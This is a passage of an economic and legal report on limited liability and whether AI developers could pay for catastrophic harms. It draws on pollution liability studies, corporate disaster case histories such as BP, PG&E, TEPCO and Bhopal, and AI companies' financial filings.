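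In June 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself or if there were ordinary grounds for piercing the corporate veil. The ruling gave new protection to parents in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared the two groups of plants between 1994 and 2003, using the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Akey and Appel compared plants that belonged to the same parent in the same year, and emissions of the same chemical, so a parent's general decline or a change in demand for a chemical could not produce the result.

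In the five years after the ruling, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. Any single percentage is rough because nearly 85% of the plant-by-chemical records show no ground pollution, but the increase was about as large among plants that had already been polluting the ground. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents.

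Several details suggest that liability was the cause. Plants with no parent company, for which the ruling should not have mattered, did not pollute more. Air and water pollution did not clearly change either, which fits because Superfund clean-ups mostly concern the ground. The increase came from subsidiaries with poor records of paying their suppliers on time, the ones most likely to leave the parent with a bill.

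The plants became 15–17% less likely to alter their production processes in ways that cut pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Their output and employment hardly changed, so increased production does not explain the extra pollution. Shavell's model predicts this reduction in care, which is clearer here than in Texas, where much of the change came from firms leaving.

The chance that a subsidiary had a very bad payment record also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel suggest that parent companies may have left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's insolvency became cheaper for the parent, though the extra pollution could also have damaged the subsidiaries' finances.

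The 5–9% estimate measures the effect of a partial loosening of liability while other regulation stayed in place, not the whole effect of limited liability. The ruling removed one way of reaching a parent's money, but the subsidiary could still lose everything it had, and another federal law still regulated how working plants handled their waste.

The study also provides evidence about managers' motives, the weak point of the fourth premise. The increase in pollution was concentrated in companies whose executives gained the most when the share price became more volatile, as holders of stock options do. It was also about three times as large for parent companies closer to financial distress. Akey and Appel warn that the protected and unprotected plants in these smaller groups differed in other ways, so these two findings are less certain than the main one. But they are what one would expect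 if managers were responding to financial incentives.

### Moving the hazard to someone who cannot pay

Companies can go further and hand dangerous work to a separate firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for work that makes people ill long after exposure. By the time the workers sue, a small firm that took on the work may have little money or no longer exist. In a book chapter of the same title, they link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to faster entry of small companies into risky industries, and suggest that firms were shedding hazardous work to protect their assets.

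This evidence is indirect because it measures the number of companies, not their precautions, and small companies might enter a hazardous industry for other reasons, such as lighter regulation. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* also casts doubt on the count. It uses differences in when and how American states adopted their own versions of Superfund, and concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier production but had not necessarily become more numerous. It also finds that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that a state's pollution levels affected its choice of liability rule. So liability can deter polluters on the whole even though small firms partly escape it.

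More recently, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracked sales of American oil and gas wells. Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold, and they tended to go to firms with lower revenues. After the sale, they produced about as much as similar wells that had not changed hands, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so a nearly exhausted well can be a net liability to a company that expects to pay for plugging but worth buying for one that doesn't. Small firms may also run old wells more cheaply, which would be a legitimate reason for some of the sales.

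Evidence from the structure of corporate groups supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The Strategic Management Society's *new study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra corporate layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies may have put more layers above plants that were already dirty. In that case, the layers would protect the parent's money but would not have made anyone less careful.

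### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

Underground petrol tanks provide a good test of whether firms take more care when insurers charge careless firms more. Steel tanks corrode and leak, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than the petrol station's entire future profits. In the late 1980s federal regulations therefore required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to provide this cover, and the funds charged owners of old, leak-prone tanks no more than other owners.

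By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising the petrol tax. Michigan closed its fund, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance, whose price depended on how likely their tanks were to leak. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed tanks over 14 years and found that leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. They estimated that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and, at $125,000 a leak, saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Owners responded to the premiums by closing or replacing bad tanks before they leaked.

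Michigan is unlikely to have switched because its tanks were getting better anyway, since officials there expected a larger future problem than other states had. Careful owners also could not have sorted themselves into private insurance, because everyone preferred the subsidised state fund where there was one.

The comparison tests Shavell's distinction between insurers who can observe care and those who cannot. It does not test the judgment-proof problem directly, because tank owners on both sides of the state line had insurance. The private insurers succeeded because they knew that bare steel tanks are a hazard and that double-walled tanks hardly corrode, and anyone can find out which kind a station has.

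### An experiment with real victims

In any of these studies, something else may have changed along with the firms' liability. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who is able to pay. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), participants played either a firm or a bystander. Both first earned their money by doing a task, so that they would think of it as their own. The firm then chose whether to pay for a safety measure that made an accident less likely. If an accident happened, the bystander, who was sitting in the same laboratory, lost money.

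The experiment had six versions. Participants played under no liability, strict liability or negligence, and under each rule the harm was either small enough for the firm to compensate in full or too large for that. Participants played two sets of five rounds, and the experimenters picked one at random to pay out.

Participants bought the safety measure more often under either liability rule than under none, and the two rules worked equally well. Whether the firm could afford to compensate the victim made no difference.

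The judgment-proof theory predicts that last result, even though it looks like evidence against the theory, because the experiment's safety measure was all or nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the measure costs $10 and cuts the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points. Anyone who would lose at least $50 in an accident should buy it. A player with $60 should buy it whether the harm is $60 or $600, because the player's own expected saving is $12 either way. Being unable to pay changes the decision only for a player with less than $50. In Shavell's model, a firm can buy a little more or a little less safety, so any shortfall in its assets reduces its care. The experiment did not give participants that choice, so it could not have detected this effect.

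Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, did find in a laboratory experiment that firms invested too little in reducing a harm when they could not pay their full share of it. Two firms jointly caused the harm, and each could spend money to make it smaller. The result is consistent with Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's finding that a firm has no reason to reduce a harm that will still exceed its assets. However, the experiment is hard to compare with the one by Angelova and her colleagues because it involved a second firm.

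In the experiment by Angelova and colleagues, participants who were not liable for anything paid for safety far more often than predicted, although a purely selfish player would never have done so. As a result, introducing liability improved matters much less than predicted. Many people evidently do not want to hurt a stranger, even if avoiding it costs them something.

Law may also strengthen this reluctance. *Laws and Norms* describes an experiment in which participants could gain by taking actions that might harm strangers. In some versions, the experimenters enforced liability so weakly that harming people was still profitable. Overall, liability rules made participants behave more pro-socially, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. If people treat a liability rule partly as a statement of what they owe others, it could influence them even when they could not pay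 the damages.

It isn't clear how much of this applies inside a company. The players decided alone, with small sums at stake and the victim in the room. An executive decides with other people's money, under pressure from investors, and may never meet anyone the decision harms. After Bestfoods, plants cut back on pollution control even though their managers presumably did not want to harm their neighbours.

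### From wells and tanks to AI developers

None of these studies covers AI developers. When applying the judgment-proof theory to AI companies in 2025, Trout cited evidence from environmental liability, namely Boomhower's study of drillers and Ringleb and Wiggins's study of hazardous industries. A comparable study of AI would be hard. Texas had more than 8,000 producers and a steady supply of orphan wells, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and there are no AI catastrophes to count. Researchers could instead measure how precautions, such as the time spent testing a model before release, change after a new law alters what developers might owe. But they would need records that companies mostly keep private, and with so few companies it would be difficult to separate the law's effect from other changes in the industry.

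The environmental evidence is still relevant because pollution mostly harms people who never bought anything from the polluter. Trout argues that liability matters more for such harms than for harms to customers, who can take their business elsewhere if a product seems dangerous. The escaped computer worm that Van der Merwe and his co-authors imagine would also harm mostly strangers.

The Texas results probably overstate how carelessly a leading AI developer would behave, because such a developer would lose a great deal of future profit by going bankrupt, while a small driller with a few nearly exhausted wells would lose hardly any. The drillers' small size matters less. In Shavell's model, a driller facing damage many times its wealth is in the same position as the developer with $130 billion facing a $2,000 billion catastrophe.

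The listed companies in Akey and Appel are a closer match. They were often large and had professional managers, and their plants reacted more strongly than the average plant. Parents near financial distress also responded more strongly, which agrees with Evans and Gilpatric's prediction that a firm worried about running out of money will spend less on safety. However, most listed parents could have paid an average clean-up bill, and the ruling only made it easier for them to avoid paying. The study therefore shows that companies respond to a change in what they would have to pay, but not how they treat a harm that would bankrupt the whole group.

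The success of compulsory insurance would be harder to repeat with AI. Insurers could judge a driller by its past violations and a petrol station by its tanks, and they saw enough accidents to learn which precautions worked. For an AI catastrophe they would have neither a record of losses nor an agreed list of precautions. A requirement to insure might then resemble the old Michigan fund, in which careful and careless owners paid the same. It might still drive out firms that could not afford cover, as it did in Texas, where production moved to large companies with better environmental records. But the AI firms that remained would not necessarily be safer, because production would move to the largest developers, whose systems may be the most dangerous.

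The field studies offer no guide to how firms treat harm for which no court could hold them liable, because every firm studied still faced working courts and regulators. The nearest thing to evidence is the laboratory group who were liable for nothing and often paid for safety anyway. But those participants had no rivals who could get ahead while they took care.

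## Case histories: what victims received after very large corporate harms

The drillers and petrol stations in the field studies caused thousands or millions of dollars in damage. A few companies have caused billions, and the aftermath shows how much victims and governments can recover from a company after a disaster. Four cases are especially well documented: BP's oil spill in 2010, the California wildfires of 2017 and 2018, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the Bhopal gas leak of 1984.

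These cases are a selected sample because they are all famous disasters. They leave out companies that avoided disaster by spending heavily on safety for fear of lawsuits, and small firms that did great damage and closed before anybody could collect. The cases are good evidence of who pays after a disaster, but we can't learn much from them about how often liability prevents one.

### BP after Deepwater Horizon

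On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and injured 17. Oil poured into the Gulf for almost three months.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made BP liable for the whole clean-up but capped its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap did not apply to fines, and an operator lost its protection if it had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. Under heavy political pressure, BP gave up the cap within weeks and promised $20 billion for a claims fund.

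BP went on to pay about three times that amount. BP (2016) put the total cost at $61.6 billion before tax, and The Energy Year later reported a Reuters calculation of about $65 billion. These totals include fines and clean-up costs, so they do not measure the harm itself. In April 2016, a judge approved one settlement of up to $18.7 billion with the federal government and five states (Fortune, 2016).

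The payments reduced BP's tax bills, so their after-tax cost to the company was $44.0 billion. Governments absorbed about $17.6 billion, or 29% of the pre-tax total, through lower tax receipts.

BP could pay because it was huge. Investors had valued it at about $190 billion just before the explosion, and it largely insured itself. It suspended its dividend for three quarters and sold businesses to raise cash. It also had a long time to pay. BP's *2025* results (2026) put expected spill payments for 2026 at about $1.6 billion, compared with the $24.5 billion of cash its operations brought in during 2025. MarineLink's *BP Sets Aside $6.1B for Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments* (2026) reported that in December 2026, more than 16 years after the explosion, BP put $6.1 billion into a trust to cover everything it still owed the federal government and the five states.

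Individuals and businesses waited less time than the governments, but some waited years. In February 2016 a court estimated that more than 85,000 people and businesses with valid claims were outside the main private settlement. By that July, BP had settled most of these claims or had them dismissed.

The chief executive, Tony Hayward, lost his job within months. The company pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but no individual went to prison.

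The prospect of liability does not appear to have made BP careful. Five years before the Gulf spill, an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers and cost it more than $1 billion in compensation. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had also saved the companies time and money. But nobody can say whether BP would have taken even more risks with the well if it had feared lawsuits less.

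BP may also have expected a much smaller bill, because the first company to cause a disaster on a new scale has no precedent for what it will cost. The obvious comparison was the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska, which cost Exxon $4.3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP pays the $61.2 billion price for 2010 Gulf oil spill*. A manager who used that spill as a guide would have expected to pay about a fourteenth of what BP eventually paid.

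### Pacific Gas and Electric after the wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to most of northern California. Its equipment started many of the October 2017 fires in the state's wine country. In November 2018, a worn, nearly century-old hook on one of its transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

Californian courts hold a utility strictly liable for property burned in fires that its equipment starts. PG&E had liability insurance of about $840 million for the 2017 fires and $1.4 billion for the Camp Fire, and expected claims of more than $30 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, but kept operating and reorganised its debts, unlike Character.AI, which put its business up for auction.

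PG&E left bankruptcy in mid-2020 after agreeing to pay more than $25 billion for wildfire losses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Local governments received cash, as did insurers that wanted to recover what they had already paid to many homeowners. The fire victims received a trust nominally worth $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares.

This arrangement made people part-owners of the company that had burned down their homes. The trust held about 478 million shares, more than a fifth of the company. The shares had to reach about $14 each for the trust to be worth what PG&E had promised, but in mid-2021 they were trading at around $10, according to a news story reprinted by United Policyholders. The trustee at the time, John Trotter, chose to wait for a better price. By 30 June 2021, the trust had paid out $436 million, or 3.2% of the fund's nominal value.

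The trust eventually gained from waiting. It sold its last shares in December 2023, which brought its total funds above $14 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*. But by then it had valued the victims' losses at far more than $13.5 billion. By 31 October 2026 it had awarded $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion, the Fire Victim Trust (2026) reported. That leaves the victims about $5.6 billion short of their awards, eight to eleven years after the fires. Each victim gets 71.25% of their award, with no further distributions to come. The last 1.25 percentage points came after a tree-trimming contractor settled a lawsuit with the trust.

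The insurers also took a loss, accepting $11 billion for claims of around $20 billion. This was a smaller proportion than the victims received, but the insurers were paid sooner and the value of their payment didn't depend on the share price.

PG&E's existing shareholders kept their shares, even though creditors in a bankruptcy normally have to be paid in full before shareholders keep anything. The victims voted for a plan that fixed the size of their fund before anyone had valued their claims, so they bore the later shortfall. The shareholders still lost heavily, as the share price fell from around $70 before the 2017 fires to about $14 in mid-2025.

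PG&E might not have been able to cover the missing $5.6 billion, even though its stock market value was $37 billion by then (PG&E 2026). Part of that value comes from money that new investors put in after the bankruptcy, and they might have stayed away if the old claims had still been open. The company was close to the limit of what it could pay, and the division of the loss depended on bargaining as well as on that limit.

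Neither strict liability nor an earlier disaster had led PG&E to replace the old hook. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people, and a jury later convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety laws. PG&E may have left the hook in place because it hoped its regulator would let it recover wildfire costs from its customers, and so expected to pay little itself. The record does not show how much that hope influenced its maintenance budget.

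After the bankruptcy, PG&E began burying power lines and shut off electricity more often on dry, windy days. Liability probably contributed, but so did regulators, new state laws and a federal judge supervising the company's probation. PG&E's lines still cause fires, and by the end of 2025 it had paid $3.3 billion for fires in 2019, 2021 and 2022, including $1.9 billion for the Dixie Fire of 2021. That fire broke out while the trust was waiting for the share price to recover, so victims of the earlier fires stood to lose money if PG&E had to compensate the new victims.

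PG&E's chief executive left shortly before the company's bankruptcy. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, but no executive faced charges for those deaths.

### Tokyo Electric Power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), faced the harshest liability rule of the four companies. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator strictly liable for all the damage an accident causes, with no upper limit. Courts are still applying the rule. *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees. The court held TEPCO responsible regardless of negligence and did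 not hold the government responsible.

The company had far less money than the disaster cost. Investors valued it at about ¥3.4 trillion the day before the tsunami, and the law required it to have only ¥120 billion of cover for each plant. Shareholders who later sued its executives put the total cost at ¥22 trillion, or about $158 billion at the time, according to Fortune (2022). Their estimate consisted of ¥8 trillion to compensate victims, ¥8 trillion to dismantle the plant, and ¥6 trillion to decontaminate the area and store the waste.

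TEPCO has nevertheless paid more compensation than either American company. By 31 July 2026 it had paid about ¥11.74 trillion, according to its *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). About ¥4.0 trillion had gone to individuals, and ¥7.6 trillion to businesses, other organisations and decontamination. The rest was early provisional payments. TEPCO has also promised not to automatically reject claims made after the legal deadline, according to its *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026).

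Almost all the cash came from the state. TEPCO (2026) reported that by July 2026 it had received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contract with the government and ¥11,546.6 billion in grants from a state-backed body, the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The total, ¥11.74 trillion, equals the compensation paid because TEPCO applies for more whenever it is about to run out. In July 2026 it applied for the 171st time, and another round of assistance followed on 25 November, according to TEPCO (2026).

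TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators help repay the grants through yearly payments to the state-backed body, and these payments will continue for decades. Much of the money comes from their electricity customers, including customers of companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Taxpayers cover the interest and some of the other costs.

TEPCO's shares fell by more than 90%, the company stopped paying dividends, and in 2012 the state-backed body invested ¥1 trillion and took a majority of the voting rights. But TEPCO never went bankrupt, so its bondholders and banks did not have to write off its debts. Lenders who expect such a rescue have less reason to check how safe a borrower's plants are.

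In 2022 a Tokyo court also ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, or about $97 billion. The four were effectively judgment-proof, since they could have paid only a tiny fraction of that sum. A higher court overturned the order in June 2025, three months after Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges.

The lawsuits show what TEPCO knew. A 2002 government assessment found that large tsunamis could strike that coast. In 2008 the company's own engineers used it to calculate that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the plant. The executives asked for further study and did not build a higher seawall. In court they argued that the 2002 data were unreliable.

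Suppose that a seawall would have prevented the meltdowns and would have cost ¥50 billion (an invented figure). A company with ¥3.4 trillion to lose should have built it if the chance of such a tsunami over the wall's life was above about 1.5%, while a company that expected to pay the whole ¥22 trillion should have built it if the chance was above 0.23%. If the executives believed that the chance was around 1%, TEPCO's limited assets could explain why there was no wall. If they thought it was practically zero, as their defence suggests, no liability rule would have led them to build one, even if TEPCO had had unlimited money. The court record is not enough to establish which they believed.

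### Union Carbide after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. Official records list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, a subsidiary 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide Corporation.

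India's government passed a law taking over the victims' claims and sued the parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The company argued that the case belonged in India, and in 1986 the American judge agreed. The government then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, with some encouragement from India's Supreme Court, the two sides settled for $470 million.

That is about $820 for each person killed or injured, if divided equally. The judges had assumed about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, but the government later recognised nearly 528,000 minor injuries.

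*Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), a Supreme Court of India judgment, gives the court's reasons for accepting so little. The subsidiary's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or roughly $63 million at the exchange rate used in the settlement. India would have had to ask American courts to enforce any award above that. Indian law imposed "absolute" liability, which allows even fewer defences than strict liability, so Union Carbide could have argued that a judgment on that basis violated its right to due process. The victims needed money urgently, and a trial might have taken many years.

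The parent company, Union Carbide, had annual sales of more than $9 billion and a market value of about $3.4 billion before the leak. After fighting off a hostile takeover in 1985, it sold its best-known consumer brands and paid out much of the money to shareholders. India went to court to stop it from stripping its assets, and in 1986 the company promised to keep $3 billion available. In Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's terms, Union Carbide was closer to a disappearing defendant than to a judgment-proof one, because it had the money but the victims had no reliable way of collecting it.

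The $470 million arrived on time in 1989, but legal challenges delayed its distribution. A second Supreme Court ruling released the money in 1991. It also allowed criminal proceedings to resume, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm’s Immunity* reported. Interest and a falling rupee increased the fund, which let the authorities pay victims a second time after 2004. Victims received more than 30 billion rupees in total, about four times the settlement's original value in rupees.

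People still dispute whether that was enough. The government went back to court in 2010 to seek more than $1 billion in further compensation, and other groups asked for $8.1 billion, according to The Open University's *Bhopal 2023*. The Supreme Court refused in 2023, noting that the government itself had once described the fund as more than sufficient. The 1991 ruling had also made the Indian state responsible for any shortfall and told it to buy medical insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later. It never did, which the court called "gross negligence". Dow, which had acquired Union Carbide in 2001, argued that it did no business directly in India and that the court had no jurisdiction over it, according to Dow's *Government of India Curative Petition*.

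Insurance covered roughly half of the settlement, and shareholders gained when the share price rose on the news. Prosecutors had charged Warren Anderson, the chairman at the time of the leak, with culpable homicide, but he never returned to India to face trial. In 2010 an Indian court convicted several local managers of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison.

When the gas escaped, managers had switched off the refrigeration unit for the chemical, and the flare meant to burn off leaks was out of service. The plant was losing money and had cut its staff. The plant resembles the firm in Evans and Gilpatric's model for which poor profits are a bigger threat than lawsuits. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, but sabotage would not explain why the safety equipment was out of use.

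The expected cost of an accident in India was probably low as well. The official in charge of compensation calculated that Bhopal's victims eventually received nearly six times what road accident victims would have, so managers who looked at ordinary Indian awards would have expected the company to pay little even for a terrible accident. No known document shows that managers made such an estimate.

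### How far the money stretched

The table compares each company's approximate market value just before its disaster with the bill for that disaster. PG&E's bill combines the trust's awards to victims with the insurers' claims.

| Company | Value beforehand | Bill | Bill as multiple of value | Who else bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | $190 billion | $62 billion paid | 0.3 | Governments, through lower taxes |
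| PG&E | $35 billion | $40 billion claimed | 1.1 | Victims and insurers |
| TEPCO | ¥3.4 trillion | ¥22 trillion estimated | 6.5 | The state and electricity customers |
| Union Carbide | $3.4 billion | $3.3 billion claimed | 1.0 | Victims and the Indian state |

A large, solvent company can therefore be made to pay far more than $10 billion, though discussions of judgment-proof companies sometimes assume otherwise. BP paid more than $60 billion and is still in business. When the liability approached or exceeded what the company was worth, others bore part of the loss. In Japan, the state paid quickly and will spend decades recovering some of the money. In California, the shortfall fell mostly on the victims and their insurers.

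PG&E and Union Carbide faced bills of about the same size relative to their value, but PG&E paid about 60% of what victims and insurers claimed, while Union Carbide paid about 14% of what India claimed. India's figure was an opening demand, so the true gap is probably smaller. PG&E's power lines and customers were in California, under the control of American courts, whereas most of Union Carbide's assets were on a different continent from its victims. An AI system that runs in an American data centre can cause damage anywhere in the world, and foreign victims may struggle to collect even from a rich developer.

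The three companies that paid the most also kept earning money after their disasters. BP still had its oil fields, and the two utilities had customers who could not easily go elsewhere, so all three could pay over many years out of later income. An AI developer that lost its customers after a catastrophe would not have that income.

BP and Union Carbide could have paid for a great deal of harm, but both still had disasters. These cases show that a solvent company can be badly careless, so making AI developers richer or better insured would not by itself make them safe. They do not contradict Shavell's theory, which is about companies that cannot pay.

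A state can also run out of money. TEPCO's ¥22 trillion was about 4% of Japan's annual GDP, an amount the government could borrow. A $20 trillion catastrophe, like the larger one in the earlier illustration, would cost well over half of the United States' annual GDP, and it might damage the economy from which the government would have to raise the money.

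## Company filings: what AI developers could pay and whose money is protected

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, which made it easier to estimate how much an AI developer could pay after a disaster. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported, based on the filing, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Anthropic could have paid BP's $62 billion bill for the Gulf oil spill twice out of cash, whereas BP needed years of later income to pay it.

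### What the developers have

The table compares Anthropic with five other developers. The figures for Alphabet, which owns Google, and for Meta come from their annual reports for 2025 and their share prices at the end of that year. OpenAI's valuation dates from a March 2026 funding round, and SpaceX's from its February 2026 merger with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The figures for Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models for anyone to download and run, date from a September 2025 funding round. Anthropic's valuation dates from late May 2026, when investors put in $65 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

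| Developer | Cash and securities ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127 | 3,800 |
| Meta | 82 | 1,700 |
| SpaceX | Less than Anthropic | 1,250 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 965 |
| OpenAI | Less than Anthropic | 852 |
| Mistral | 2 (newly raised) | 14 |

Cash is a rough guide to what a company could pay because it leaves out debts and future profits. Meta owed $59 billion in long-term debt at the end of 2025, and its lenders would also have claims on its assets if it failed. Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion that year, so it could cover the cost of BP's spill with about six months' profit.

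According to Williams, Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026. Its revenue more than doubled over the next three months, to $11.6 billion, and it reported its first operating profit. Revenue then reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At least for now, Anthropic no longer fits the description of a developer that loses billions of dollars a year and takes risks to survive. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. Williams thinks the company can easily afford this if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand levels off.

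These commitments could reduce what victims collect. A bankrupt company can usually reject contracts like these, but its suppliers can then claim their losses, and those claims rank equally with the claims of injured people. Suppose Anthropic has $130 billion left after a disaster and owes victims $500 billion. If it also owes suppliers $300 billion, even after they resell the computing power, everyone gets about 16 cents on the dollar and the victims collect $81 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would collect the whole $130 billion. The owners lose everything either way, so the commitments weaken compensation more than deterrence.

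### A scale of harms

The US government estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued each life saved at $13.7 million when deciding whether a safety measure was worth its cost. At that value, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $13.7 trillion. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, assuming it killed about 625,000 Americans.

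The last three columns divide each cost by what the company has.

| Harm | Cost ($ billion) | Anthropic's cash | Anthropic's valuation | Alphabet's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion-dollar accident | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Hurricane Katrina | 125 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| One million deaths | 13,700 | 105 | 14 | 3.6 |
| COVID-19 in the United States | 16,000 | 122 | 17 | 4.2 |

Every company in the first table could pay for a billion-dollar accident, though it would take half of what Mistral raised in 2025. Damage on the scale of Katrina would use up nearly all of Anthropic's cash and cost about nine times what investors valued Mistral at. Alphabet could pay for it with a year's profit. None of the companies could pay for a million deaths. Even if all six could be sold at the prices in the table and everything went to the victims, the sales would raise about $8.6 trillion,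 or 63% of the cost. That total is too high because it counts Alphabet's stake in Anthropic twice.

A court's award can differ greatly from the harm. The jury in the Tesla case valued the loss to one victim's parents at $59 million, and a million awards of that size would total $59 trillion. The Bhopal settlement came to about $820 for each person killed or injured, and at that rate a million victims would receive less than $1 billion. Whether a developer could pay therefore depends partly on which country's courts hear the claims.

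American courts also usually refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses if they suffered no injury or property damage. Lost economic output makes up about $7.6 trillion, nearly half, of Cutler and Summers's $16 trillion estimate. A developer whose system caused a pandemic might never owe most of that lost output, however rich it was. Using the full $16 trillion to argue that developers are judgment-proof would therefore overstate what they would owe, but the unpaid part would still be an externality.

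### Whose money victims could not reach

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If a court award bankrupted OpenAI, Microsoft would lose that stake. Victims could not make it contribute anything else, even though it is worth trillions of dollars, because limited liability protects large and small shareholders in the same way.

If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, Amazon might lose its investment as a shareholder but still compete with victims for the remaining money as a lender and supplier. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 by buying convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' financial newsletter series *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. As a noteholder, Amazon would have shared what was left of a bankrupt Anthropic with the victims. The notes are now turning into non-voting shares, which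 puts Amazon behind the victims. But Amazon has also arranged a credit facility for Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years, according to Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter.

Some lenders would be paid before the victims. A secured lender has first claim on a particular asset, such as a building, and can take it or its value if the borrower doesn't pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and owes $8 billion to a bank and $10 billion to victims. If the bank's loan is secured on all the assets, the bank gets its $8 billion and the victims get the remaining $2 billion. If the loan is unsecured, the bank and the victims share the assets in proportion to what they are owed, and the victims get about $5.6 billion.

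A company can also use assets that it never owns. Augment Pulse reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders apparently intend to keep this debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. If Anthropic failed, the chips would go back to the separate company and its lenders, and victims could not have them sold to pay their claims. This would be true whatever the reason for the arrangement, which is most likely cheap financing, since lenders charge less when they can count on getting the chips back.

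In a corporate group, victims can normally claim only against the company that harmed them. If SpaceX kept its AI business in a separate subsidiary, for example, people injured by its AI model could claim against that subsidiary's assets but not against the rocket business. The $1,250 billion in the table would then be far more than SpaceX could be forced to pay.

Founders have the same protection as other shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "Class F" share, which the seven co-founders will hold through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but has no economic rights, so it entitles them to no profits and loses no value in a bankruptcy. The founders can lose money only on their other shares. The filing also allows some existing shareholders to sell shares in the public offering. Their proceeds are safe from any later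 claim against the company, and the buyers take on the risk of a collapse.

### When courts pierce the veil

Courts seldom make shareholders pay a company's debts. They usually require evidence that the shareholder treated the company's money as their own or used the company to commit fraud, and the company's lack of money is often not enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian in New York had been hit by a taxi from a fleet that William Carlton ran through ten corporations, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The state's highest court refused to hold Carlton personally liable just because the corporation that owned the taxi had so little money.

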